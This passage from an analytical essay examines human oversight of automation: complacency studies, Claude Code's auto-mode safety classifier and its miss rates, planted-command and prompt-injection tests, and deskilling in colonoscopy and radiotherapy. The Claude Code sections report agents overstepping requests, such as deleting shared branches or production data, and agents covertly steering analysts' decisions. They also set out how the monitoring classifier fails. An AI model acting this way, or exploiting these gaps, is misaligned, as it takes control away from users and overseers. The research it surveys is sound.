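Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, raised a more basic objection to the word "complacency". Someone with three tasks to do at once can't watch the gauges all the time, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. In their view, missed failures prove complacency only if she looked less often than was optimal. The definition NASA used to classify aircraft incidents, which Parasuraman and colleagues quote in the 1992 report, similarly requires an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", and a high miss rate alone doesn't show that the assumption was unjustified.

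An example using the gauge experiment's timing shows how much this matters. A malfunction stays visible for ten seconds, so a participant who glances at the gauges every ten seconds, or 60 times in a ten-minute block, will see them all. If she glances every 20 seconds, she will see about half. Suppose she loses one point on the other tasks for each glance and 20 points for each missed malfunction.

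| Glances per block | Failures caught | Points lost, 2 failures | Points lost, 7 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | All | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | Half | 50 | 100 |
| 0 | None | 40 | 140 |

With two failures in a block, the best strategy is never to look. A participant who follows it makes no mistake, even though she catches neither failure. With seven failures, she should look every ten seconds, and someone who catches only a third of them is looking far too rarely. The best strategy also depends on the point values. If each glance loses half a point, constant checking loses 30 points in either case, and even the participant with two failures should do it. The experimenters set no such values, so a detection rate of 32 per cent can't by itself show that anyone was complacent.

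Comparing the groups partly answers the objection. People with alternating software faced an average of four and a half failures per block and caught more than 80 per cent of them. People whose steady software failed seven times per block had more to gain from looking but caught far fewer, even though both groups had the same instructions. Unless the alternating group looked too often, the group with seven failures looked too little, which is complacency by Moray and Inagaki's own standard. The comparison does not show that people with only two failures per block looked too little, so the objection still holds for them.

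Avril, Cegarra and colleagues measured checking directly by recording how long participants looked at an automated task over 90 minutes, at four levels of reliability. People looked at it less and less when the software never failed, and more and more when it always failed. Both changes were much smaller among participants who had planned periods of manual control, so handing control back appears to affect where people look as well as what they detect. In the groups without such periods, people who came to trust the software more also looked at it less. Looking away from software that never fails is sensible as long as it stays reliable, but the participants could not know that it would.

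The clerk has the same difficulty. With the higher catch rate, reading suggestions is worth her time under the cost rule only while the classifier's accuracy is below about 98 per cent. At 99 per cent she is right to stop, at least by the department's figures, but she should start again if accuracy falls to 96 per cent. She is unlikely to notice the drop once she has stopped reading, so the department would have to find it from an audit sample and tell her.

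## Coding agents: from approving each action to acting by default

A coding agent uses a language model to carry out software tasks in many steps. It reads and edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer, including commands that can delete or publish data. The programmer judges one proposed action at a time, much as the clerk judges one suggested category. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first asked for approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

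Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced an experimental alternative in March. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions, so the user no longer approves each one. Anthropic opened auto mode to all users in July, and on 14 August it began making it the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Users can still switch back.

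### How experienced users supervised the agent

Even before auto mode, users could let the agent run without approving anything, and many did so more often as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of them, and that the share was over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

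Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt the agent, because they can refuse at the next prompt. Users who let the agent run can only interrupt it, and they do so when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, users who make this change go from being a gate to being a switch, and their interruptions suggest that they are still watching the agent.

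The same figures also fit a less comforting account, in which many users have stopped approving actions without replacing approval with much else. The Decoder, a news site, noted that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The share of auto-approved sessions rose by some 20 percentage points, while the share of interrupted turns rose by only 4.

An interruption rate has the same weakness as the acceptance rate in injury coding, because it depends on how often the agent goes wrong as well as on how often people notice. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input even if nobody watched more closely. People also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32 per cent. They interrupted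 because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent, and because they had received enough help to go on alone in 7 per cent. If experienced users interrupt for the same mixture of reasons, they interrupt to add context or corrections in only about 3 per cent of turns.

The curve also compares different people at different session counts. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the data in February must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to let it act without approval from the first week. The default also mattered, because everyone began with manual approval and could only move away from it.

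Choosing between the two accounts requires knowing what share of the agent's harmful actions experienced users stop, which the usage data don't include. The data do show less supervision where a mistake is probably harder to spot. Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies build on its models, and found some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that sorted the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic attributes the difference to approving each step becoming impractical as the number of steps grows.

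The longest runs suggest that habit played a part along with the agent's competence. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th-percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumping when Anthropic released new models. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the fall in interventions more reassuring, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

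### How auto mode decides

Approval prompts delay the agent as well as the person. Inc. Russia reports that in Anthropic's study of its own workforce, agents spent 80 per cent of session time waiting for a human reply. Even a non-technical employee would have needed half her working time to read everything her agents produced in a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that people approve 93 per cent of prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

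Auto mode sends only some of the agent's actions to the classifier. Actions that change nothing, such as reading or searching files, go ahead immediately. So do edits to files inside the project, because the programmer can review and undo them with version control (software that keeps earlier versions). Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites, go to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Both decisions are based on the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision.

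*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of this design on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. The quick first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless actions, or about 850. Adding the second stage cut these false alarms to 0.4 per cent, or about 40. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent, measured on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

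In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. This is hard for a person to judge too. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated copies of the code on her own machine, and the agent prepares to delete the ones on the team's server. Her request is related to the deletion but doesn't clearly authorise it. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so it should block the deletion.

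Given the 17 per cent figure, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had switched off all checks but "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully. When the company made auto mode the default in August, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

After a block, the agent normally keeps working. It receives the reason and either looks for a safer way or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. If a script started the agent and nobody is there to ask, the run stops.

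False alarms alone would rarely cause this hand-back. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, twenty false alarms would take about 5,000 actions on average, and three in a row would be extremely unlikely if they were independent. Three consecutive blocks will therefore usually mean that the agent keeps trying something the classifier doesn't allow. The user then has to take over a run she may not have followed, as ARMADA's operators do. But she knows something has gone wrong, which should make her read more carefully than she would at the fiftieth routine prompt.

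### Testing people with planted commands

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment on how carefully people read ordinary permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

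The testers rejected the dangerous command in 13.6 per cent of cases, and the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, so we can calculate how often both caught the command and how often both missed it.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
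| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers rejected about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed, where their help would have been most useful. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six. A manager who has a person review the commands a classifier allows, and multiplies the two miss rates, will therefore overestimate the protection.

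Testers blocked about 17 per cent of planted commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the complacency in the gauge experiments, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more of the fastest clickers.

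Even with a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, review can still be worthwhile under the cost rule if reading the prompt takes less than about a seventh of the time needed to do the step by hand. A glance at a command often takes less than that. But at that catch rate, about six in seven dangerous commands get past the reader, so a prompt can't be relied on to make a dangerous agent safe.

There are good reasons to doubt that the figure applies directly to working programmers. Anthropic sells the agent, organised the study and published the result when announcing its new default, so it had an interest in prompts performing poorly. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at risk. Some may have noticed the danger and reasonably decided that nothing there mattered. A programmer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully, though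 she might also trust an agent that had worked well for her for months. Low stakes explain the fall during the sessions less well, since the stakes were equally low throughout.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. From May to June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions.

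These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the two modes could still be equally dangerous. As an invented example, suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and seriously harmful actions occur in ten sessions in each mode. If the safety systems flag 160 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the rate of harm is the same. Users also chose their own mode, and those who insist on manual approval may be doing riskier work. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

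Anthropic commissioned the outside tests that accompanied the announcement. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file, and none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that, soon afterwards, an outside researcher defeated auto mode in several small tests.

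Independent researchers have concentrated on unclear requests, which Anthropic's classifier had trouble with. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode with tasks that were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had authorised. Another study, *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave Claude Code and two other agents 2,208 underspecified requests about running software systems. Between 55.8 and 67.8 per cent of the runs broke at least one of the test's limits, according to *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian press report by Playtech. Because the requests were chosen for their ambiguity, these studies can't show how often agents break limits in ordinary work. They do show that a low miss rate on clearly dangerous commands is weak evidence of a low miss rate on commands whose danger depends on what the user meant.

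### A decision the classifier did not learn from the user

The works department's classifier, the Bureau's autocoder and ARMADA's robots all learned from people who had made the decisions themselves. Auto mode instead uses a general classifier, which has learned nothing from the particular user, to decide whether to approve an action. The classifier follows the same template for everyone, written by Anthropic, though users or their employers can edit three parts of it: which servers and code repositories count as trusted, which kinds of action to block, and which exceptions to allow. It considers what the user has written in the current session only to judge whether she authorised the action.

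Someone who installs Claude Code today therefore starts with the same default rules as someone who has used it for 750 sessions. The evidence for letting the agent act by default came from Anthropic's test sets and other people's sessions. In the February data, users had loosened their checks individually. In August, Anthropic changed the default for everyone on the affected plans who had not set a different one, regardless of their experience with the agent.

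Users can still make some decisions permanently. Claude Code lets them write permission rules that allow an action, deny it or require a prompt for it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, deny rules apply in every mode, and an action that matches an "ask" rule needs the user's approval even in auto mode. Such rules give the user what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. A programmer who never wants the agent to deploy software without her approval can require a prompt for that action and avoid prompts for hundreds of others.

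By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had a rule that let shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to approve almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Auto mode was stricter for these users, and Anthropic suspends their broadest rules while it is on. Manual approval had already stopped protecting them, which is part of the case for changing the default.

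Users can also write instructions in plain language. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, in which a team might write "never commit secrets" (never save passwords into the shared code). Such an instruction can express more than a permission rule, but Claude Code doesn't enforce it in the same way. A permission rule can block a command, a file path or a web address, but it can't recognise a password because it doesn't inspect what a file contains. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared written security rules with the product's built-in controls. An automatic count found that the controls could cover 16.6 per cent of the rules, and labels by human annotators suggested that the true figure was lower. For most written rules, users therefore depend on the agent to follow the text.

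The table compares these arrangements with the calendar agent that Maes and Kozierok built in the 1990s, which did learn from its user.

| Arrangement | Where the decision comes from | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The user, each time | Her next answer |
| Permission rule | The user or her employer, in advance | An edit to the rule |
| Written instruction | The agent's reading of the user's text | An edit to the text |
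| Auto mode | Anthropic's template, the settings and the current session | Anthropic's updates and edits to the settings |
| Calendar agent | The user's past decisions | Every new decision |

A classifier that learned from each user could learn that a programmer wants to rebuild the same test server every morning. Auto mode may block the step repeatedly until she adds an exception. But responses to approval prompts would be poor training data. The testers approved 86 per cent of the planted commands, so a system that treated each click as a preference, as the calendar agent treated accepted suggestions, would learn that they wanted dangerous commands to run. Anthropic avoids this by keeping the template independent of the user's habits.

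Corrections would make better examples, because a user who interrupts the agent to explain a mistake has thought about it. The system would still have to work out how far each correction applies. "Don't touch that server" may apply for the next ten minutes or permanently, and the assistant should probably ask which before treating it as a standing preference. The user would also need to be able to see and delete what the system had stored, as she can with a permission rule.

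### Reviewing plans and answering questions

Claude Code can explore a project and present a plan before it changes anything. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39 per cent of these plans but only 3 per cent of single permission requests. By August, the rejection rate for permission requests was less than half what Anthropic had reported in March.

A plan is easier to judge than a permission prompt. It usually comes near the start of a task, in ordinary language, and the user can compare it with what she wanted. Permission prompts come dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work, and each shows a single command whose effects she has to infer. Plans also fit how people divide the work with agents. Anthropic found that in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, people mostly decided what to build and left the agent to decide how.

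The difference between the two rejection rates doesn't show that people read plans thirteen times as carefully as single commands. Users may reject a plan to refine it, or because they dislike it even though it is safe. Most single commands are harmless, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. If 3 in 100 were objectionable, someone who caught every one would reject 3 per cent. Only the planted commands show that the testers were not reading that carefully.

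An agent following a good plan can also run a careless command partway through, which the user couldn't have seen when she approved the plan, so plan review and action review catch different mistakes. These data support having the person review the plan and the classifier review the actions more than they support having the person approve both, at least where a mistake can be undone. For changes to a production system, Anthropic's advice to review the actions oneself still applies.

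The agent can also return a decision to the user by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 completed turns and counted the most common reasons the agent stopped.

| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
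| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Nearly half of the stops were therefore about what the user wanted, like the robot's question about which hole to use, and only about a tenth were requests for approval. Auto mode still allows questions about what the user wants. According to Anthropic's documentation, no permission mode automatically approves the tool Claude Code uses to ask its user questions.

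Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Claude asks more questions on complex tasks, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some idea of its own uncertainty, but adds that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Counting questions also misses the cases where an agent should have asked but guessed instead, which *Coding Agents Are Guessing* examined. In that study, warnings about possible consequences did not significantly reduce agents' tendency to go ahead when it was unclear what they should act on.

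An explicit rule requiring agents to ask first can have a large effect. According to Playtech, *Overeager Coding Agents* tested four products and six models in about 7,500 runs. When researchers removed one sentence requiring the user's consent, the share of runs in which Claude Code did more than requested rose from zero to 17.1 per cent. Across the whole study, Claude Code and two other agents overreached in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent of runs, while OpenHands, which asks permission before continuing, did so in only 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. Within the same product, rates differed by up to 15.9 percentage points depending on the model.

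The sentence worked in a test with a clear boundary, and agents won't always follow written rules so well. But it takes almost no effort to write, and it has the agent ask when it is about to exceed the request, which takes less of the user's attention than a prompt for every command.

Even when an agent asks the user to decide, the answer may not be the user's own. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty experienced analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. They had to make four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. Without telling the analysts, the researchers had instructed each agent to favour a randomly chosen option and to argue for it without misrepresenting the data.

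The analysts chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the agent had had no influence. Analysts who had stated a preference before they heard the agent's arguments changed their minds in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed, and in 6 per cent when it agreed. Afterwards, 77 per cent of the analysts used at least one of the agent's arguments to explain their choices, but only 15 per cent said where the arguments came from.

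This is not strictly automation bias, because both options were defensible and the agent may have given good reasons. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* reports two limits that Anthropic acknowledged: the experiment covered a single task, and the researchers had deliberately given the agents a preference. In ordinary work, an agent that offers a choice between approaches may have a weaker preference or none.

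The result suggests that a user's answers are weaker evidence that she is still deciding. If Claude Code presents two approaches and recommends the first, her agreement is weak evidence of what she would have chosen alone. The agent could ask for her choice before it shows its recommendation, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics planned to do with some participants in its coding experiment. A team could reserve this step for decisions that are hard to reverse.

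## Colonoscopy and radiation oncology: specialists' skills after AI arrives

A doctor who performs a colonoscopy (an endoscopist) draws a camera back through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the same video and draws a box around anything suspicious. It works in suggest mode, since the doctor decides whether what is in the box needs removing. Before clinics had this software, they counted how often their doctors found adenomas, so researchers can study how well specialists work when the suggestions stop. Nobody has measured this for the injury coders.

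The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. A doctor who finds one adenoma in each of 20 patients, three in each of another 5 and none in the remaining 75 has a rate of 25 per cent. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. But nobody knows how many adenomas the patients had, so a falling rate can mean either a less careful doctor or healthier patients.

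### Four Polish centres before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. The centres were part of a trial that switched the software on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

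The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it. They compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

| Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma or cancer | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
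| Afterwards, software on | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the reason for the examination and differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). That corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from 28.4 per cent to about 21.5 per cent.

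The bottom row of the table shows that even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they started using it, although that difference could be due to chance. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If the Polish doctors and patients had stayed the same and the software had helped that much, the detection rate with the software on should have been about 36 per cent. Either the software helped much less than usual, or something lowered detection both with and without it. A loss of skill that affects only unassisted work doesn't explain the low rate with the software on.

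Budzyń and colleagues suggest that if doctors in a trial's unassisted group have already used AI, their results may no longer represent ordinary care. A trial that compared only the last two rows of the table would appear to show a 3-point gain from AI, because it would omit the 28.4 per cent that the doctors achieved before AI was introduced.

### Patients, workload and effort

Whether a procedure used AI depended on its date, not on the doctor's choice. But the comparison between the earlier and later periods was not randomised, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, just after the software arrived. The centres used the freed capacity for diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382.

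Rosenbluth suggests in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that doctors may have paid less attention to each colonoscopy because they had about twice as many to do. This is possible, but the count covers only diagnostic examinations, and many of the additional ones replaced screening, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less.

A change in the patients is harder to rule out. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent, which should raise it. Adjusting for such differences changed the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69. However, the adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. People from a waiting list may also have been healthier in ways nobody recorded.

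A few doctors account for much of the decline. The five women's combined adenoma detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4. At their earlier rates, the two groups would have found adenomas in about 40 more of the later patients, about 26 of them examined by the five women. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the largest falls, at centres with high initial rates, may partly be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. That can explain which doctors' rates fell furthest, but it explains the overall fall only if the first three months were unusually good for the doctors as a whole.

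Even if the decline was real and the software caused it, it may not have been deskilling, which is a loss of ability. The doctors averaged only about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies each in the later period, not counting the early ones that the researchers left out. Someone who has done thousands of colonoscopies is unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma that quickly. The doctors probably searched less thoroughly once they had got used to a box appearing on the screen.

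Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used detection software. But the Polish records did not include how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown a change in effort. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Romańczyk said the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less or examined patients differently. The researchers also did not test whether the decline could be reversed.

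In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, one of several letters the journal printed about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when software reliably takes over one part. An endoscopist might spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing every fold of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the software is absent or wrong. The argument is reasonable in general, but the Polish detection rates show little sign of such a benefit, since they were no higher on AI days than before the software arrived.

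In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. That description fits the evidence and is more cautious than much of the press coverage.

### No loss in Norway or Japan

In a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors as they worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or larger, a measure that doesn't require laboratory analysis of the tissue.

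| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Neither group's unassisted detection changed significantly. Almost all of the inexperienced doctors' apparent gain of more than 4 points came from a change in who did the examinations. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did 299 of the group's 678 colonoscopies in the first phase and only 56 of 476 in the last. The odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between doctors but not for changes in the patients, is close to 1. Patients in the last phase were older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes tend to raise the detection rate, so they could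 have hidden a loss of skill.

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The lower end of each confidence interval is compatible with a fall of about 5 points, or about 4 points for all 13 doctors together. The inexperienced doctors had been in the study for an average of nearly two years by the last phase, so ordinary learning could also have concealed a loss. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose anything.

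The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. That would fit a change in effort better than a loss of ability. But it would be of limited help to a clinic that intends to keep the software, because its doctors will be in the same situation as the Polish doctors whenever the system is down.

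A study of continued AI use also found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed a centre that had the software in half of its examination rooms for three years. They matched 2,356 assisted colonoscopies with as many unassisted ones. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of patients before the software arrived maintained a higher detection rate even without it, and the others did not get worse. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study covered one centre, excluded beginners and had developers of the software on its team.

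A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), draws a more worrying conclusion from the same data. Doctors found larger adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with tiny growths. Patients with cancer may also have ended up more often in the rooms without AI, despite the matching. Either way, the letter raises a good objection to the detection rate, which has been useful partly because it indicates how thoroughly a doctor searches. Software that points out tiny adenomas can raise the rate without making anyone search more thoroughly.

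Trainees may even benefit from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The colonoscopy studies give some reason to suspect that doctors search less carefully when they alternate between assisted and unassisted work, but little reason yet to believe in a lasting loss of skill.

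### A year with a planning system in radiation oncology

Radiation oncologists destroy tumours with radiation while trying to spare the healthy tissue around them. A dosimetrist, a specialist in treatment planning, works out the plan with help from a physicist, and the doctor guides the patient's care. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) describe the first year of an AI planning system they call RadPlan at a North American hospital group with five sites. RadPlan produces a first plan for the staff to review and adjust.

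The study's 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and 5 workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

RadPlan was a success by the hospital's usual measures, with planning 15 per cent faster and the plans slightly better. But one dosimetrist who used to produce three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's. A physicist noticed that the software's suggestions had all started to look right to him, even when they weren't perfect. A senior oncologist said his intuition was "rusting", because he less often sensed immediately that something was wrong with a plan.

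How much the software changed the work depended on the case and the person. For routine tumours, even sceptics thought it rational to accept the software's plan and move on. One senior oncologist ignored the software for a patient with unusual anatomy. Some less experienced staff trusted it even in complex cases.

By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. In a workshop, the researchers asked "a couple of dosimetrists" to make a plan without AI. They managed, but took longer than they used to. Ehsan and colleagues call this "demonstrable deskilling", which is too strong. They report no times from before RadPlan, so the comparison seems to rest on memory, and the participants had been discussing loss of skill for months. The paper also attributes one remark about the exercise to a participant it lists as a physicist.

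The hospital's figures didn't show the change because they measured the staff and the software together. The same can happen in colonoscopy. Suppose a doctor alone would find 70 of 100 growths, the software would find 90, and each misses growths independently of the other. Together they would find 97. If the doctor's unaided detection fell to 50, together they would still find 95. The doctor's unaided rate would have fallen by 20 points, but the combined rate would show a drop of only 2 while the software was on.

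In radiation oncology the change was even less visible, because nobody counted the plans that dosimetrists no longer drew up. Drawing up fewer may have been sensible. If RadPlan's first plan is as good as the best of four handmade ones, the other three were useful mainly as practice. Before deciding whether to pay for that practice, the hospital would need to know what it was worth.

### What the staff and researchers proposed

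After staff raised concerns, the researchers added a display to RadPlan that showed what colleagues had decided in similar cases, when and why. Participants said the display helped them notice things the software could not know, such as a foreign patient's visa running out, and reminded them that colleagues overrode the software. It may well have made them more critical. But it evidently did not prevent the decline that people described, since they were already reviewing its records in a workshop in the sixth month, and the reports of slower manual planning date from the ninth.

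The researchers and staff then developed a broader set of measures, in three steps.

| Step | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Notice a change early | An alert when someone approves a borderline plan instantly |
| Contain | Stop it from spreading | A colleague reviews the plan with the AI off |
| Recover | Rebuild the skill | Monthly planning drills without AI |

They also proposed listing decisions that the hospital should never automate, and setting aside some of the hours that RadPlan saves for practice. Ehsan and colleagues assessed these ideas in workshops, where 7 people from healthcare and 10 from software development applied them to scenarios. The workshops can show whether professionals find the measures sensible, but not whether the measures preserve anyone's skill. Mori told Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that deskilling currently has no established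 solution.

Some staff had already started to practise on their own. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. A physicist organised a weekly bet in which the team predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. The bet made people commit to an answer before they saw the software's, as in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' planned experiment. If the team had kept the predictions, the hospital would have had a small record of independent judgement.

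### What the two designs can show

Budzyń and colleagues measured a result that matters to patients, under real working conditions, before and after the software was introduced. But they did not observe how the doctors searched, so they could not tell a loss of ability from a loss of effort or a change in the patients. Ehsan and colleagues watched people take shortcuts and asked them why, but did not measure what those people could do without the software.

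The evidence from oncology staff does not show what caused the Polish decline. An endoscopist has to notice something on a moving picture within seconds, while a dosimetrist can compare several plans at a desk. A dosimetrist's weaker judgment of plans is little evidence about whether an endoscopist still looks behind every fold of the bowel.

What a manager should do depends on why doctors are finding fewer adenomas. If they can still find them but search less carefully, practice sessions may achieve little, and reminders or feedback on their detection rates may work better. If they have lost the ability, reminders won't bring it back. A manager could find out by giving the doctors recordings with known adenomas, telling them it is a test, and comparing the results with their routine work. Doctors who do as well as ever on the test but find fewer adenomas in routine work are searching less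 carefully.

### Measuring unaided skill before the handover

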